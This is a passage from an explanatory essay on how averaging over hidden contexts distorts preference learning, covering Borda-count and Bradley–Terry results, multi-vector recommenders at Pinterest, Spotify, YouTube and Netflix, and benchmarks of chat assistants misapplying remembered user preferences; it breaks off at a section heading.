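Uniform sampling is the easiest assumption to relax. In Halpern and colleagues' version, some options may come up more often than others, and an option's Borda count is its chance of beating an option drawn with those same frequencies. Real data can depart further from uniform sampling, because a recommender logs choices among films that it selected to show together. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that when the two options in a pair are not drawn independently, the result can fall arbitrarily far below the best average. They raise this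 concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. The hidden context there includes the user's task, since one chatbot may be better at code and another at letters. This worst-case result doesn't establish that the leaderboard's ranking is wrong.

The assumption that each score can be set freely is also unrealistic, since a reward model computes every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can score one reply above another that every annotator prefers. A real model can therefore give worse advice than the Borda count would.

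### When different wants produce the same comparisons

When the contexts are equally frequent, A, B and C tie at one win each. Adding film D, a duller comedy worth 5 on any evening, makes Ruth's order A, C, D, B when she is alone and B, C, D, A when she is with friends.

| Film | Wins alone | Wins with friends | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
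| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding D puts C first, although D is never Ruth's favourite and her choices among the other three films stay the same. Like the decoys in the previous section, D is worse than C on every evening, but it beats B when she is alone and A when her friends are there. In the decoy experiments the extra option changed what people chose, but here the fitting rule produces the effect. If the new film had been a documentary worse than A on every evening, A would have come first.

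Chatbot training can have a similar problem, because a language model can produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of near-copies among the candidate answers can change the scores, and they describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The proof that it works assumes that choices between two answers approach an even split as the answers become more alike, so it would not cover someone who reliably picks the slightly better of two near-copies.

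Recommending C is right when C is the comedy. But suppose C and D are two docudramas, worth only 1 and 0.5 to Ruth on any evening. She still ranks the films A, C, D, B when she is alone, because B is worth 0 to her then, and B, C, D, A when she is with friends. Her comparisons are the same as before, so the model recommends C, which is now worth 1, ahead of two films that average 5. A service that knew the context could recommend a film worth 10 to her. Of the 9 points she loses, 5 come from averaging and 4 from learning from comparisons.

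Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring a compromise that no group strongly objects to. This fits the comedy, but the docudrama wins exactly as many comparisons. An option can come second in every context even if the person hardly wants it.

More comparisons would not help, because both versions of C would produce the same data even if the data were unlimited. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind with two options and two equally likely contexts. Option *a* is always worth 0. In one case, *b* is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, for an average of 1. In the other case, it is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Either way, *b* wins half the comparisons. A method that uses only comparisons must rank the options the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Comparisons are therefore not enough, in general,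 to rank options by average utility, let alone to recover the averages themselves.

One objection is that real choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about how strong a preference is, because people waver more when two options are close. Suppose that within each context Ruth's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to half her utilities. A then beats C in 46 per cent of comparisons if C is the comedy and 68 per cent if C is the docudrama, so the better film wins most comparisons in both cases.

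That doesn't always work, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. With the same noise, a difference of 1 wins 62 per cent of comparisons, and a difference of 10 wins only about 99 per cent. Suppose a documentary is worth 10 on one evening in five and 0 on the others, while a sitcom is worth 0 on that evening and 1 on the others. The documentary then wins 0.2 × 99.3 + 0.8 × 37.8, or about 50 per cent of the time. The two programmes look equal in comparisons, even though their average values are 2 and 0.8.

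Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this size are unavoidable in the worst case. Their setting has many users who each supply one comparison, but we can replace the users with Ruth's evenings. At this level of noise and with many options, no method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best option's average utility. They prove that the Borda count guarantees about 16 per cent. Repeated comparisons within a single known context would remove the problem, because the Bradley–Terry fit would then recover the utility differences for that context.

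Comparisons do preserve the order of the averages under some conditions. The simplest is that every context gives the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a less obvious case, in which the hidden context adds a random amount to each option's utility. If these amounts average zero, are independent across options and follow the same distribution, and if the differences between them can be close to zero, the fitted scores rank the options by average utility. A viewer whose liking for each film varies separately from day to day might come close to this. Ruth's preferences don't, because company lowers A's utility by 5 points from its average, raises B's by 5 and leaves C's unchanged, so the amounts are not independent and don't follow the same distribution.

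The difference between counting comparisons and averaging values matters most when a rare context has high stakes. Suppose a driver prefers the scenic route on nine trips in ten, when it is worth 6 and the fast road 5. On the tenth she is catching a plane, and the fast road is worth 10, while the scenic route makes her miss her flight and is worth −50. The scenic route wins 90 per cent of comparisons but averages only 0.4, against 5.5 for the fast road. An app that couldn't tell the trips apart should recommend the fast road. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that giving full weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous when they belong to a few people in a crowd. That concern is weaker here, since the gains and losses all fall on the same driver.

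### Strong wants that look like indifference

Averaging can also hide the fact that a person cares about something at all. Take the man who writes to his employer in the morning and to his sister at night. Suppose a formal tone adds 1 to the utility of a message to his employer and subtracts 1 from the utility of a message to his sister. If he writes to both equally often and the model cannot see the recipient, the average weight on formality is

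$$0.5 \times (+1) + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

Someone who doesn't care about tone would also have a weight of 0. The weight would still be 0 if the two effects were +5 and −5. With the original effects, if he wrote to his employer 60 per cent of the time, the weight would be 0.2, which looks like a mild taste for formality that he never has.

Once the weight is 0, the model's choice depends on minor features. Suppose he also slightly prefers short messages, and this preference is worth 0.1 with either recipient. Given a short casual draft and a long formal one, the model always picks the short one, even for his employer. In that case the short draft is worth 0.1 and the formal one is worth 1. Recommender systems that average a user's tastes into a single list of weights can fail in the same way.

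Comparisons of a casual and a formal message of the same length would split evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split fits three explanations equally well. The answers may be random, annotators may have stable but opposing preferences, or they may have no preference but have to pick something. They propose asking the same annotator twice and letting annotators decline to choose, which would distinguish these explanations.

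The paper is about differences between annotators, but its method also works for one person if we replace annotators with occasions. The table shows the method applied to someone who chooses each of two films half the time and whose contexts are equally common.

| Reason for the even split | Asked twice on one evening | Asked on two separate evenings | Allowed to say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
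| Random choice | Answers differ half the time | Answers differ half the time | Still chooses |
| Opposite wants in two contexts | Answers agree | Answers differ half the time | Still chooses |
| No preference | Answers differ half the time | Answers differ half the time | Declines |

The gap between the second and third columns measures how much of the disagreement comes from the context. It would be 50 percentage points for Ruth choosing between A and B, and zero for someone choosing at random. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their theory, and it might work less well on real people. People who are asked the same question twice in an evening may remember their first answer and repeat it, as Huber and colleagues suspected some of their students did. This would make random choices look like a firm preference. Waiting longer before asking again,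 while the circumstances are still the same, would reduce this risk.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take another approach with distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores for each option instead of a single number.

### When the mix of contexts changes

An average also depends on how often each context occurs, so the advice can go wrong even if what the person wants in each context stays the same. The table shows which film ranks first as Ruth spends more of her evenings alone, using the utilities from the start of this section and a value of 5 for D.

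| Evenings alone | Highest average | Most wins among A, B, C | Most wins with D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | B | B | B |
| 45% | C | B | C |
| 50% | C | Three-way tie | C |
| 55% | C | A | C |
| 65% | A | A | C |
| 70% | A | A | A |

Suppose the service learned from a winter in which Ruth was alone on 70 per cent of evenings. It recommends A, which averages 7 points an evening. In summer her friends come more often, and she is alone on only 30 per cent of evenings. A now averages 3, while B would average 7. Her preferences when alone and in company haven't changed, but A, which was the best recommendation the service could make in winter without knowing whether she was alone, is now 4 points an evening worse than B.

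Without D, a much smaller change in the data can alter the ranking produced by a model fitted to comparisons. If the share of evenings alone falls from 51 to 49 per cent, the model's top-ranked film changes from A to B, although C has the highest average at both shares. Adding D makes the comparisons less sensitive to this share, but it also keeps C in first place when the share is 65 per cent, where A has the higher average.

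The mix of contexts can differ between training and use even if nothing in the person's life changes. Ruth might rate films only when she is alone, because her friends don't want to wait while she does it. All her ratings would then come from watching alone, although she does half her viewing with friends. The service would score A at 10, C at 6 and B at 0, and would recommend the documentary even when she is with friends who want an action film.

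The same can happen across people. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from a sample of annotators to a wider population of users. The college-admissions chatbot would have this problem if a school in a poor district adopted it.

A service that recorded who Ruth was with for each rating could work out new averages when the mix of evenings changed, as long as it had ratings from both kinds of evening. It could not do this from the averages alone, because a film that averages 7 could be worth 10 on 70 per cent of evenings and 0 on the rest, or 7 every evening. Only the second film would keep its score if her friends came more often.

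## Recommender systems that keep one profile for many occasions

A large streaming service can't learn a separate score for every pair of viewer and film, because most viewers have never played most of the films. Instead, it usually describes each viewer and each film with a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. To score a film for a viewer, the service calculates the dot product of their vectors by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

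### What lies halfway between two interests

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for documentary content and one for action. A pure documentary is (1, 0) and a pure action film is (0, 1). Real vectors have hundreds of numbers that a computer learns from data, and these rarely have such clear meanings.

The simplest way to build a viewer's vector is to average the vectors of what she has chosen. If Ruth has played equal numbers of documentaries and action films, her vector is (0.5, 0.5), and each kind of film scores 0.5. Now add a docudrama that lies midway between them. Services often scale every item's vector to length 1, so the docudrama is (0.71, 0.71), and it scores

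$$0.71 \times 0.5 + 0.71 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

The service recommends the docudrama, which Ruth doesn't want on any evening.

The dot product gives the docudrama a score of 0.71 because it partly resembles what Ruth likes, but a partial resemblance is worth nothing to her. The arithmetic would be fine if the docudrama were worth 0.71 to her every evening, just as the comedy in the last section was worth 6. The service is therefore wrong both to average over contexts and to treat a film that partly resembles a good choice as a fairly good one.

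The docudrama can still outscore documentaries when Ruth's viewing is uneven. If documentaries make up 70 per cent of her record, they score 0.7 and the docudrama scores 0.71. Having more interests makes the problem worse. With five unrelated interests in equal shares, an item that matches one of them scores 0.2, and an item that mixes all five scores 0.45.

Building Ruth's vector in a better way would not solve the problem either if the films' vectors stay fixed. Whenever a viewer's vector gives two different films positive scores, a unit-length film midway between them scores more than their average, and so beats at least one of them. This holds however many numbers the vectors have. The service has to change the films' vectors instead. For example, it could add a third number that is higher for docudramas than for documentaries or action films, and give Ruth a negative value for it.

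### Pinterest's many vectors

Engineers at Pinterest, where people save images called pins, found the problem in real vectors. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user interested in painting, shoes and science fiction. When the engineers merged the vectors of three pins, one for each interest, the result was in a region best described as "energy boosting breakfast".

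Their system, PinnerSage, kept these interests apart. Each day it used Ward's method to cluster the pins a user had saved or clicked in the past 90 days. In this method, every pin starts as its own cluster. The method repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, and stops when the next merger would join pins that are too far apart. The number of clusters therefore depends on the user's pins, and was three to five for a light user and 75 to 100 for a heavy one.

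PinnerSage then represented each cluster by its medoid, the pin with the smallest total squared distance to the others. An average can land somewhere irrelevant, but a medoid is always something the user actually chose. Each cluster also got an importance score, which was higher if it contained many pins or recent ones:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_{i} e^{-0.01\, t_i}$$

Here *t* is the time since the user acted on pin *i*. If the time is in days, a pin from 90 days ago counts about 41 per cent as much as one from today. Finally, the system drew three medoids at random, favouring the important clusters, and recommended pins close to each. A lighter version ran during the day so that new activity could affect recommendations at once.

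Pal and colleagues tested the method on users' later behaviour, allowing each method up to 400 recommendations. The table shows the improvement over a system that used only the last pin each user had acted on.

| User representation | Later choices resembling a recommendation | Later choices actually recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted towards recent pins | +28% | +14% |
| One vector from a sequence model | +31% | +16% |
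| PinnerSage, one cluster | +33% | +18% |
| PinnerSage, clusters represented by averages | +105% | +81% |
| PinnerSage, clusters represented by medoids | +110% | +88% |

Most of PinnerSage's gain came from using several vectors. With only one cluster, it was hardly better than the other single-vector methods. Replacing medoids with averages reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that averaging does little harm when the pins are already alike.

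In live tests against the weighted average, PinnerSage raised saves and clicks by 4 per cent on the home page and 20 per cent in shopping recommendations. These gains are much smaller than the offline ones, but they come from what users did when their recommendations changed.

### One vector again

Two years later, Pinterest went back to a single vector for some purposes. *PinnerFormer* (Pancha, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) explains that PinnerSage worked well for finding candidate pins but was awkward for the dozens of models that rank them. Twenty vectors of 256 numbers each add more than 5,000 numbers to every row of training data, and the data can have billions of rows. To save space, Pinterest had been giving its ranking models a weighted average of each user's cluster vectors, which merged the interests PinnerSage was designed to separate.

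PinnerFormer learns a single vector for each user with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which reads up to 256 of the user's most recent actions and their times. The transformer is trained to place this vector close to those of pins the user will save, click through to or look at for a while over the next 28 days. A second, smaller network adjusts the pins' vectors at the same time. Training can therefore push a pin away from the midpoint of two interests if people with those interests don't choose it, which is the workaround described above.

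In one test, Pancha and colleagues mixed users' future choices into a million random pins and checked how many ranked in the top ten. They gave PinnerSage an unfair advantage by scoring each future choice against whichever of the user's clusters was closest. Even with 20 clusters to pick from, PinnerSage ranked only 4.6 per cent of the choices in the top ten, compared with 22.9 per cent for PinnerFormer. In a live test on the home page, replacing the averaged cluster vectors with PinnerFormer's vector raised saves by 7.5 per cent and daily users by 0.4 per cent.

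The live test is good evidence that a learned vector beats an average, but it is much weaker evidence that one vector beats many, because PinnerSage's vectors came from a pin model not trained to predict users' future choices. PinnerFormer's recommendations were also slightly less varied for each user than those of PinnerSage with 20 clusters, and they repeated the same few pins across users far more often.

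Pinterest has since combined learning with multiple vectors. Fan, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* that a user's main interests tended to dominate a single vector, so the first stage of the recommender, which picks candidates from billions of pins, missed the minor ones. Their system infers seven interests from a user's history and adds up to five topics the user has chosen to follow. It raised saves on the home page by 1.09 per cent. A version with two inferred interests reduced saves by 0.53 per cent, while one with seven increased them by 0.86 per cent.

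When a model trains many vectors, they can become nearly identical. *MIMA* (2026) identifies this collapse as a main bottleneck on a large shopping platform, where methods with several vectors generally beat those with one. In *Mosaic* (2026), Meta's engineers describe a set of specialised user vectors and a training penalty for vectors that duplicate each other.

PinnerSage separates a user's interests but doesn't record the context each one belongs to. It would give Ruth one cluster of documentaries and another of action films, then draw from both every evening, even though the action films are for evenings with friends.

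### Using the circumstances

To connect an interest to an occasion, a service must first decide what to record about the occasion. *Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues, 2011) cites a review that compared some 150 definitions of context and concluded that a unifying definition would be hard to find. In practice, services use what they can observe, such as the time, the device and what the person has just done.

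A service can use such information in three standard ways. It can filter the data first, so that on an evening with friends it fits its model only to data from Ruth's earlier evenings with friends. It can compute her usual scores and then adjust the results, for example by moving documentaries down the list. Or it can build a context-conditioned model, which takes the circumstances as an input and learns how they change the scores.

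Filtering works with any existing model but throws away most of the data. Adjusting the results afterwards keeps all the data but can only reorder the items the first stage returned. If Ruth's averaged vector has filled the list with docudramas, reordering it won't add a good action film. A context-conditioned model avoids both problems, but engineers have to rebuild the model and train it on enough examples of each situation.

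Spotify has published one of the clearest tests of a recommender that adapts to context. Its home page mixes music and podcasts, and an established method called calibration matches the mix to each user's past listening. Someone whose listening over the last 90 days was 80 per cent music would see about 80 per cent music. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) replaced this fixed target with one that depends on the time of day, the day of the week, the device and other factors. Their model is a contextual bandit, a program that chooses an action in each situation and learns from whether it succeeded. Here the action is a mix of music and podcasts, and it succeeds if the user plays something from the page. The system then uses the chosen mix to adjust a list that the rest of the recommender has already scored.

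The program tries a random mix on 1.5 per cent of occasions. Random mixes close to the user's own average worked better than completely random ones, because extreme mixes mostly failed and the model learned little from them. The system was designed to replace the average, but it still used the average as a starting point for these trials.

In a live test, users played podcasts 36.6 per cent more often per podcast shown with the new model than with the 90-day average. Across music and podcasts together the increase was 3.93 per cent, and total listening time rose by 1.28 per cent. The podcast figure is large partly because podcasts are a small part of what people play. Context accounts for only part of the gain, since the new model also used information about each user that the old one did not.

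Feijer and colleagues also compared their model offline with an average over the last seven days, which did worse than the 90-day average. If a person's wants change in a pattern that repeats every day and every week, a shorter window doesn't help track them, because a seven-day average still blends mornings with evenings and uses less data.

Netflix engineers tried to infer the situation from behaviour. *IntentRec* (Oh and Feng, 2024) gives an example close to Ruth's, of someone who watches horror films with friends but not usually alone. The model first predicts what the viewer wants from the session, such as whether she wants to continue a series or find something new, and which genre she is likely to want. A second network then uses that prediction to predict the next title. In an offline test, the model's accuracy was 7.4 per cent higher than that of the best competing model. Predicting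 the session and the title side by side gave almost no improvement over predicting the title alone, so the benefit depended on using the first prediction to make the second. The model has no direct information about who is watching, so it might infer that friends are present only after someone has picked a horror film.

PinnerFormer also measures how much recent behaviour reveals. When Pancha and colleagues computed each user's vector once and used it for two weeks, it found 22.9 per cent of later choices. This rose to 24.3 per cent when they recomputed the vector daily, and to 26.4 per cent when they recomputed it after every action. Stable interests predicted a good part of what people chose, but the last few actions added information that a daily summary missed.

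Results from 2026 point the same way, though they are harder to interpret. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a language-model recommender that takes context and recent activity into account. It raised listening to podcasts outside users' habits by up to 5.4 per cent and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 per cent. *PAIR* (2026) reports that LinkedIn increased clicks by 7.5 per cent by selecting candidates according to what users seemed to be looking for, with the same ranking model as before. Both teams changed more than the treatment of context, so none of these figures measures the effect of context alone.

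All these gains are averages over users and occasions. A service that already handles most sessions well has little to gain on them, so an overall improvement of 1 or 2 per cent could come from a large improvement in the few sessions where the usual advice was bad. It could also come from a small improvement everywhere, and the published figures don't distinguish the two. The figures also measure clicks, plays and saves, which may not be what the person would endorse on reflection.

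### Too many situations for the data

If knowing one circumstance helps, a designer may want to record ten. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is a weekend, whether Ruth has company and whether she is tired, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A service with 500 recorded choices has, on average, less than half a choice per combination. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations without increasing the number of recorded choices.

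Splitting data by time alone can leave very little for each person in each period. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) divides the week into 35 periods and assumes a different matrix of preferences for each. A platform with millions of users can easily collect enough data for every period, but one person with a hundred recorded choices would average about three per period.

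One remedy is to let each circumstance add to or subtract from an option's score separately. The service then needs only eleven numbers for each option, one for the usual score and ten for the adjustments. However, this method can't represent effects that occur only when circumstances combine. It works if company makes Ruth want action films and tiredness makes her want something short, but not if she wants a cartoon only when she is both alone and feverish.

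Partial pooling is another remedy. It estimates the value of an option in one context by combining the data from that context with the option's overall average. Suppose Ruth has rated a film four times in some situation, with an average of 9, and its average over all situations is 5. The service treats the overall average as if it were worth a certain number of extra observations, called the prior weight. With a prior weight of 12, the estimate is

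$$\frac{4 \times 9 + 12 \times 5}{4 + 12} = 6$$

Four ratings averaging 9 move the estimate from 5 to 6. Twelve would move it to 7, and 48 would move it to 8.2. The service relies mostly on the general average when it has few ratings for a situation, and relies on it less as it collects more.

The prior weight should depend on how noisy the ratings are and how much the situations differ. In the standard version, it is the variance of ratings within a situation divided by the variance of the true averages between situations, so a weight of 12 would be right if the first variance were 12 times the second. A service that chose its weight using films people like equally in any company would pool Ruth's ratings too heavily, because she wants completely different things on the two kinds of evening.

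But even heavy pooling can give her good advice with enough ratings. In the last section's example, documentary A, action film B and comedy C have overall averages of 5, 5 and 6. After two ratings of each film in each situation, a prior weight of 12 puts A at 5.7 for evenings alone, so the service still recommends C. After four ratings, A reaches 6.25 for evenings alone and B reaches 6.25 for evenings with friends. Both estimates are far below the true value of 10, but they are high enough for the service to recommend the right film in each situation.

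When a service has no data on a user in some situation, it can also draw on data from other users. If most users want more podcasts in the morning, it can assume a new user does too until her own choices show otherwise. Spotify's bandit does something like this, because it trains one network on all users. The assumption fails for people who respond to a situation differently from most, such as a night-shift worker who may want in the morning what others want in the evening.

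YouTube data give some support to combining a stable baseline with adjustments for the situation. In *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024) predicted how likely users were to want videos from creators they hadn't watched before. For a sample of ten users, the prediction varied a lot from hour to hour, but each user's daily average stayed fairly steady. Because these are a model's predictions for so small a sample, they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

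### Showing one option for each context

A service that doesn't know who is in the room has another way to avoid the comedy. It can show Ruth both A and B and let her choose. She knows whether her friends are there, so she picks the film worth 10 every evening. If *L* is the list, its value to her is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{a \in L} u(a,z)\right]$$

With the best film for each context on the list, this equals the value of knowing the context, minus the effort of choosing.

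The list needs one place for each option that is best in some context, and there may be far fewer such options than contexts. Ruth's 1,024 combinations of circumstances might lead to only five or six different films. The list's value depends on whether she looks beyond the first film. Suppose A is first, B is second, and on evenings with friends she reaches B with probability *q* and otherwise plays A. The list is then worth 5 + 5*q* on average, so it beats recommending only C if she looks at the second film on more than one in five of those evenings.

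If a recommender fills a list with the items that have the highest average scores, the top five may all be comedies, because similar items get similar scores. Wang and colleagues describe a better procedure, which they tested on YouTube. It fills the page from the top, choosing each item on the assumption that the user has rejected everything above it. If the first video is about yoga, this assumption lowers the estimated chance that the user is in the mood for yoga, so the second video will probably be about something else.

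With numbers, suppose the service thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Ruth wants a documentary and a 40 per cent chance that she wants an action film. A film of the right kind satisfies her 70 per cent of the time, and the wrong kind never does. A documentary goes first, with a 42 per cent chance of success. If she rejects it, the chance that she wanted a documentary at all falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4} \approx 0.31$$

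A second documentary would now succeed about 22 per cent of the time and an action film 48 per cent, so the action film is ranked second.

In the live test, the procedure balanced videos from familiar creators against videos from new ones. YouTube's measure of user enjoyment rose by 0.09 per cent and the number of daily users by 0.05 per cent. These changes are tiny, but Wang and colleagues say that statistically significant ones are hard to achieve on such a large platform. As they strengthened the push for variety, the average relevance of the recommendations kept falling, since videos that users were less likely to want took the place of ones they were more likely to want. The number of daily users rose and then fell again.

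Pal and colleagues found a more favourable trade-off at Pinterest, where using more cluster vectors increased both variety and relevance, though relevance improved little beyond three vectors. The results may differ because the two companies started from different baselines. A single averaged vector fills some places with pins that match none of the user's interests, so replacing those pins does not reduce relevance. YouTube started with a stronger system and had fewer such recommendations to replace.

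Ruth's choice from a list also helps the service infer her situation. If she skips the documentary and plays the action film, she probably has company, and the service can use that in its next recommendation.

None of this works when the service makes the choice itself. Autoplay starts the next item before anyone has picked it. *MeloTune* (2026) points out that the first sign of trouble in a music queue is often a skipped song, which comes after the queue has already failed once. A skipped song wastes a few seconds. A voice assistant that reads out one restaurant may make the user miss a good dinner, since she never hears about the others, and a program that books the table without asking gives her no choice at all. Such a system could show Ruth the options first, but then it would no longer save her the trouble of choosing. If it must act without knowing the context, the comedy may again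 be the best it can do, and there is a real risk that it will pick the docudrama.

### Letting people say which occasion it is

A service can let people indicate the occasion instead of guessing it. Many streaming services let one account hold several profiles, so Ruth could make one called "Film night" and use it only with friends. By switching profiles, Ruth filters the data herself before the service fits its model. This requires no sensors or inference, and it can separate occasions that look identical in the service's other data.

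This also depends on her remembering to open the right profile. If she opens the wrong one on one evening in five, her evenings are worth 8 on average, the same as when the service correctly guessed who she was watching with 80 per cent of the time. Her mistakes also add documentaries to the "Film night" record. A new profile starts empty unless the service pools it with the old one, so its first recommendations may be worse than before.

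A mode is a lighter version of the same idea. The user picks a mood or an activity for the session, and the service adjusts its usual recommendations to suit. *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2026), a thesis, tested a system that asked listeners for their mood. On average, they rated recommendations that used their mood higher than those based only on similarity to their usual music. This suggests that people can report something useful about their situation, at least when a study asks them to, but they may not keep doing so every day.

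Pinterest users choose topics to follow, such as food or pets, when they sign up and can change them at any time. Fan and colleagues found that the pins retrieved through followed topics overlapped by only 3.2 per cent with those retrieved through interests inferred from behaviour. Switching to a learned model for the followed topics raised saves on the home page by 0.56 per cent overall, and by 1.13 per cent among users who saved little and so had short histories from which to infer their interests.

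Following a topic such as food tells Pinterest what a user likes but, unlike choosing a mode, not when they want it. The system picks among followed topics at random on each visit. Platforms have published little about how often people keep separate profiles for different occasions or switch between modes, so the benefit outside studies is hard to judge. Profiles are probably most useful for occasions that are easy to recognise and last a whole session, such as a film night. They would be less useful to someone whose wants change several times in an hour.

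Profiles also work poorly when several people share one session. *MeloTune* observes that music services treat such a session either as one arbitrarily chosen listener or as the sum of everyone's histories, and that neither captures the group's mood. "Film night" avoids this problem if the same friends come each time. Otherwise, the profile averages over the different friends, and Ruth would need a new profile for each group or a service that could detect who had arrived.

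## Assistants that remember a preference and apply it in the wrong situation

Many chatbots now save notes about their users, but they don't have a separate profile for film night. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant one Sunday that she has the flat to herself and would like a documentary. When the conversation ends, the assistant's software saves the note "User likes documentaries." On Friday she writes that three friends have arrived and asks what to put on. The software puts all its saved notes about her, including this one, before her question, and the model recommends a documentary.

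Over-application means using a remembered preference in a situation that calls for setting it aside. It happened to Ruth because the note left out that she was alone, and the model then followed the note even though her message mentioned the friends. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants often give the model all their notes in one flat list, whatever the user has asked.

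Applying one remembered preference to every situation can give worse results than averaging. A streaming service that averages at least weights Ruth's situations by how often they occur, whereas an assistant's note may come from a single remark made in a rare situation. In the earlier example, a documentary every night was worth 5 on average, against 6 for the comedy. If Ruth made her remark in an unusually quiet week and normally has company nine evenings in ten, the documentary is worth only 1 on average.

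The assistant also has an advantage over the streaming service because Ruth told it about her friends. If it can work out that the note doesn't fit the situation, it doesn't need to compromise.

### Finding the conversation that matters

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier case, in which the model can still read the old conversations and the conditions they contain. One invented user is a researcher who wants help with papers written with two collaborators. The researcher wants to keep to classical methods in work with Dr Chen, after some past disagreements, but to embrace computational methods in work with Dr Park, who argued for them.

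Each of the 756 test cases contains eight earlier conversations and a new request. In every conversation, the simulated user names the relevant person, place or tool at the start, then gradually reveals the preference by complaining about the assistant's drafts. The model has to infer which preference applies to the new request. Kim and colleagues broke the inferred and true preferences into small checkable items and had GPT-4o compare the two lists. Precision is the share of the model's items that belong to the true preference, and recall is the share of the true items that the model found, with half marks for partial matches.

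The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1 per cent precision and 64.6 per cent recall. When Kim and colleagues gave it only the conversations that shared the new request's preference, those figures rose to 69.6 and 84.5 per cent, so a large part of the difficulty was picking out the right conversations. They also read 50 of the worst answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In 86 per cent of these, the model had used a preference from a situation unrelated to the request.

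Most models did better when a user had changed their mind over time than when the user wanted opposite things in two settings. GPT-4o's combined score was 48 per cent for changed preferences and 38 per cent for preferences that depended on the setting. Kim and colleagues found that models relied on the latest conversations, which are the right ones to use when a preference has changed for good. An assistant that did the same would treat the researcher's latest session with Dr Park as a sign that the researcher had changed their mind about Dr Chen.

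These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The test was also artificial. Kim and colleagues made the task harder by choosing unusual preferences so that models could not guess them. But they also made it easier by keeping the history to eight conversations and having users announce the context every time, which real users seldom do.

### Emojis for the tax office

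Most memory systems save something shorter than the whole conversation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives models a list of notes that don't say when they apply, then asks them to write a message to someone other than the user. It combines ten invented users with 39 pairs of recipient and task, such as asking a bank's loan officer for a personal loan or explaining a tax discrepancy to the American tax authority. Each user has about 152 notes, most of them facts. Five are preferences about how the assistant should write: its role, style, tone, use of things like emojis, and the nickname it should use.

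For every combination, human annotators had decided whether each preference belonged in the message. Bold text might suit a letter to the tax office where jokes would not. Yoon and colleagues then calculated two rates:

$$\text{misapplication rate} = \frac{\text{unsuitable preferences that appear in the message}}{\text{all unsuitable preferences}}$$

$$\text{appropriate application rate} = \frac{\text{suitable preferences that appear in the message}}{\text{all suitable preferences}}$$

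A good assistant would score low on the first rate and high on the second. A model that ignored its notes would score zero on both, and one that followed every note would score 100 on both.

In one case, an unsuitable preference led an assistant to open a bank loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.69 per cent of the suitable preferences and 86.48 per cent of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 did much better, but still applied 40.95 per cent of the unsuitable ones. An average message has 3.3 unsuitable preferences and 1.7 suitable ones, so GPT-5.2 applied about 1.4 unsuitable and 1.5 suitable ones per message.

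All ten models could list every one of a user's preferences when asked, so forgetting does not explain these results. Reasoning alone did not help. When Yoon and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning, the reasoning versions applied more of the preferences that fit the situation and more of those that didn't. In one trace, the model treated the newsletter format, the sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker" as a checklist and complied with each one.

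The researchers added two plain sentences telling the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms, and this made a large difference.

| Model | Misapplied, usual prompt | Misapplied, selective prompt | Rightly applied, usual prompt | Rightly applied, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 12.80% | 88.69% | 84.87% |
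| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 40.68% | 87.63% | 84.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 14.04% | 87.93% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 21.52% | 87.33% | 86.55% |

With the selective prompt, Gemini went from the worst of these four models to the best, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did better than the version without reasoning, reversing the earlier result. The usual prompt, which imitates one that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's memory in 2025, includes the instruction that the model's notes "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Gemini may have followed that instruction more literally than GPT-5.2 did. If so, the 86 per cent reflects how Gemini interprets the instruction more than whether it can write appropriately to a bank.

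Three of the paper's authors separately judged whether each preference was suitable, and kept only the preferences on which all three agreed. They also dropped recipients about whom opinions could easily differ, such as a former partner. This makes the remaining errors hard to excuse, but it limits the result to formal letters with fairly obvious rules.

### One request in two situations

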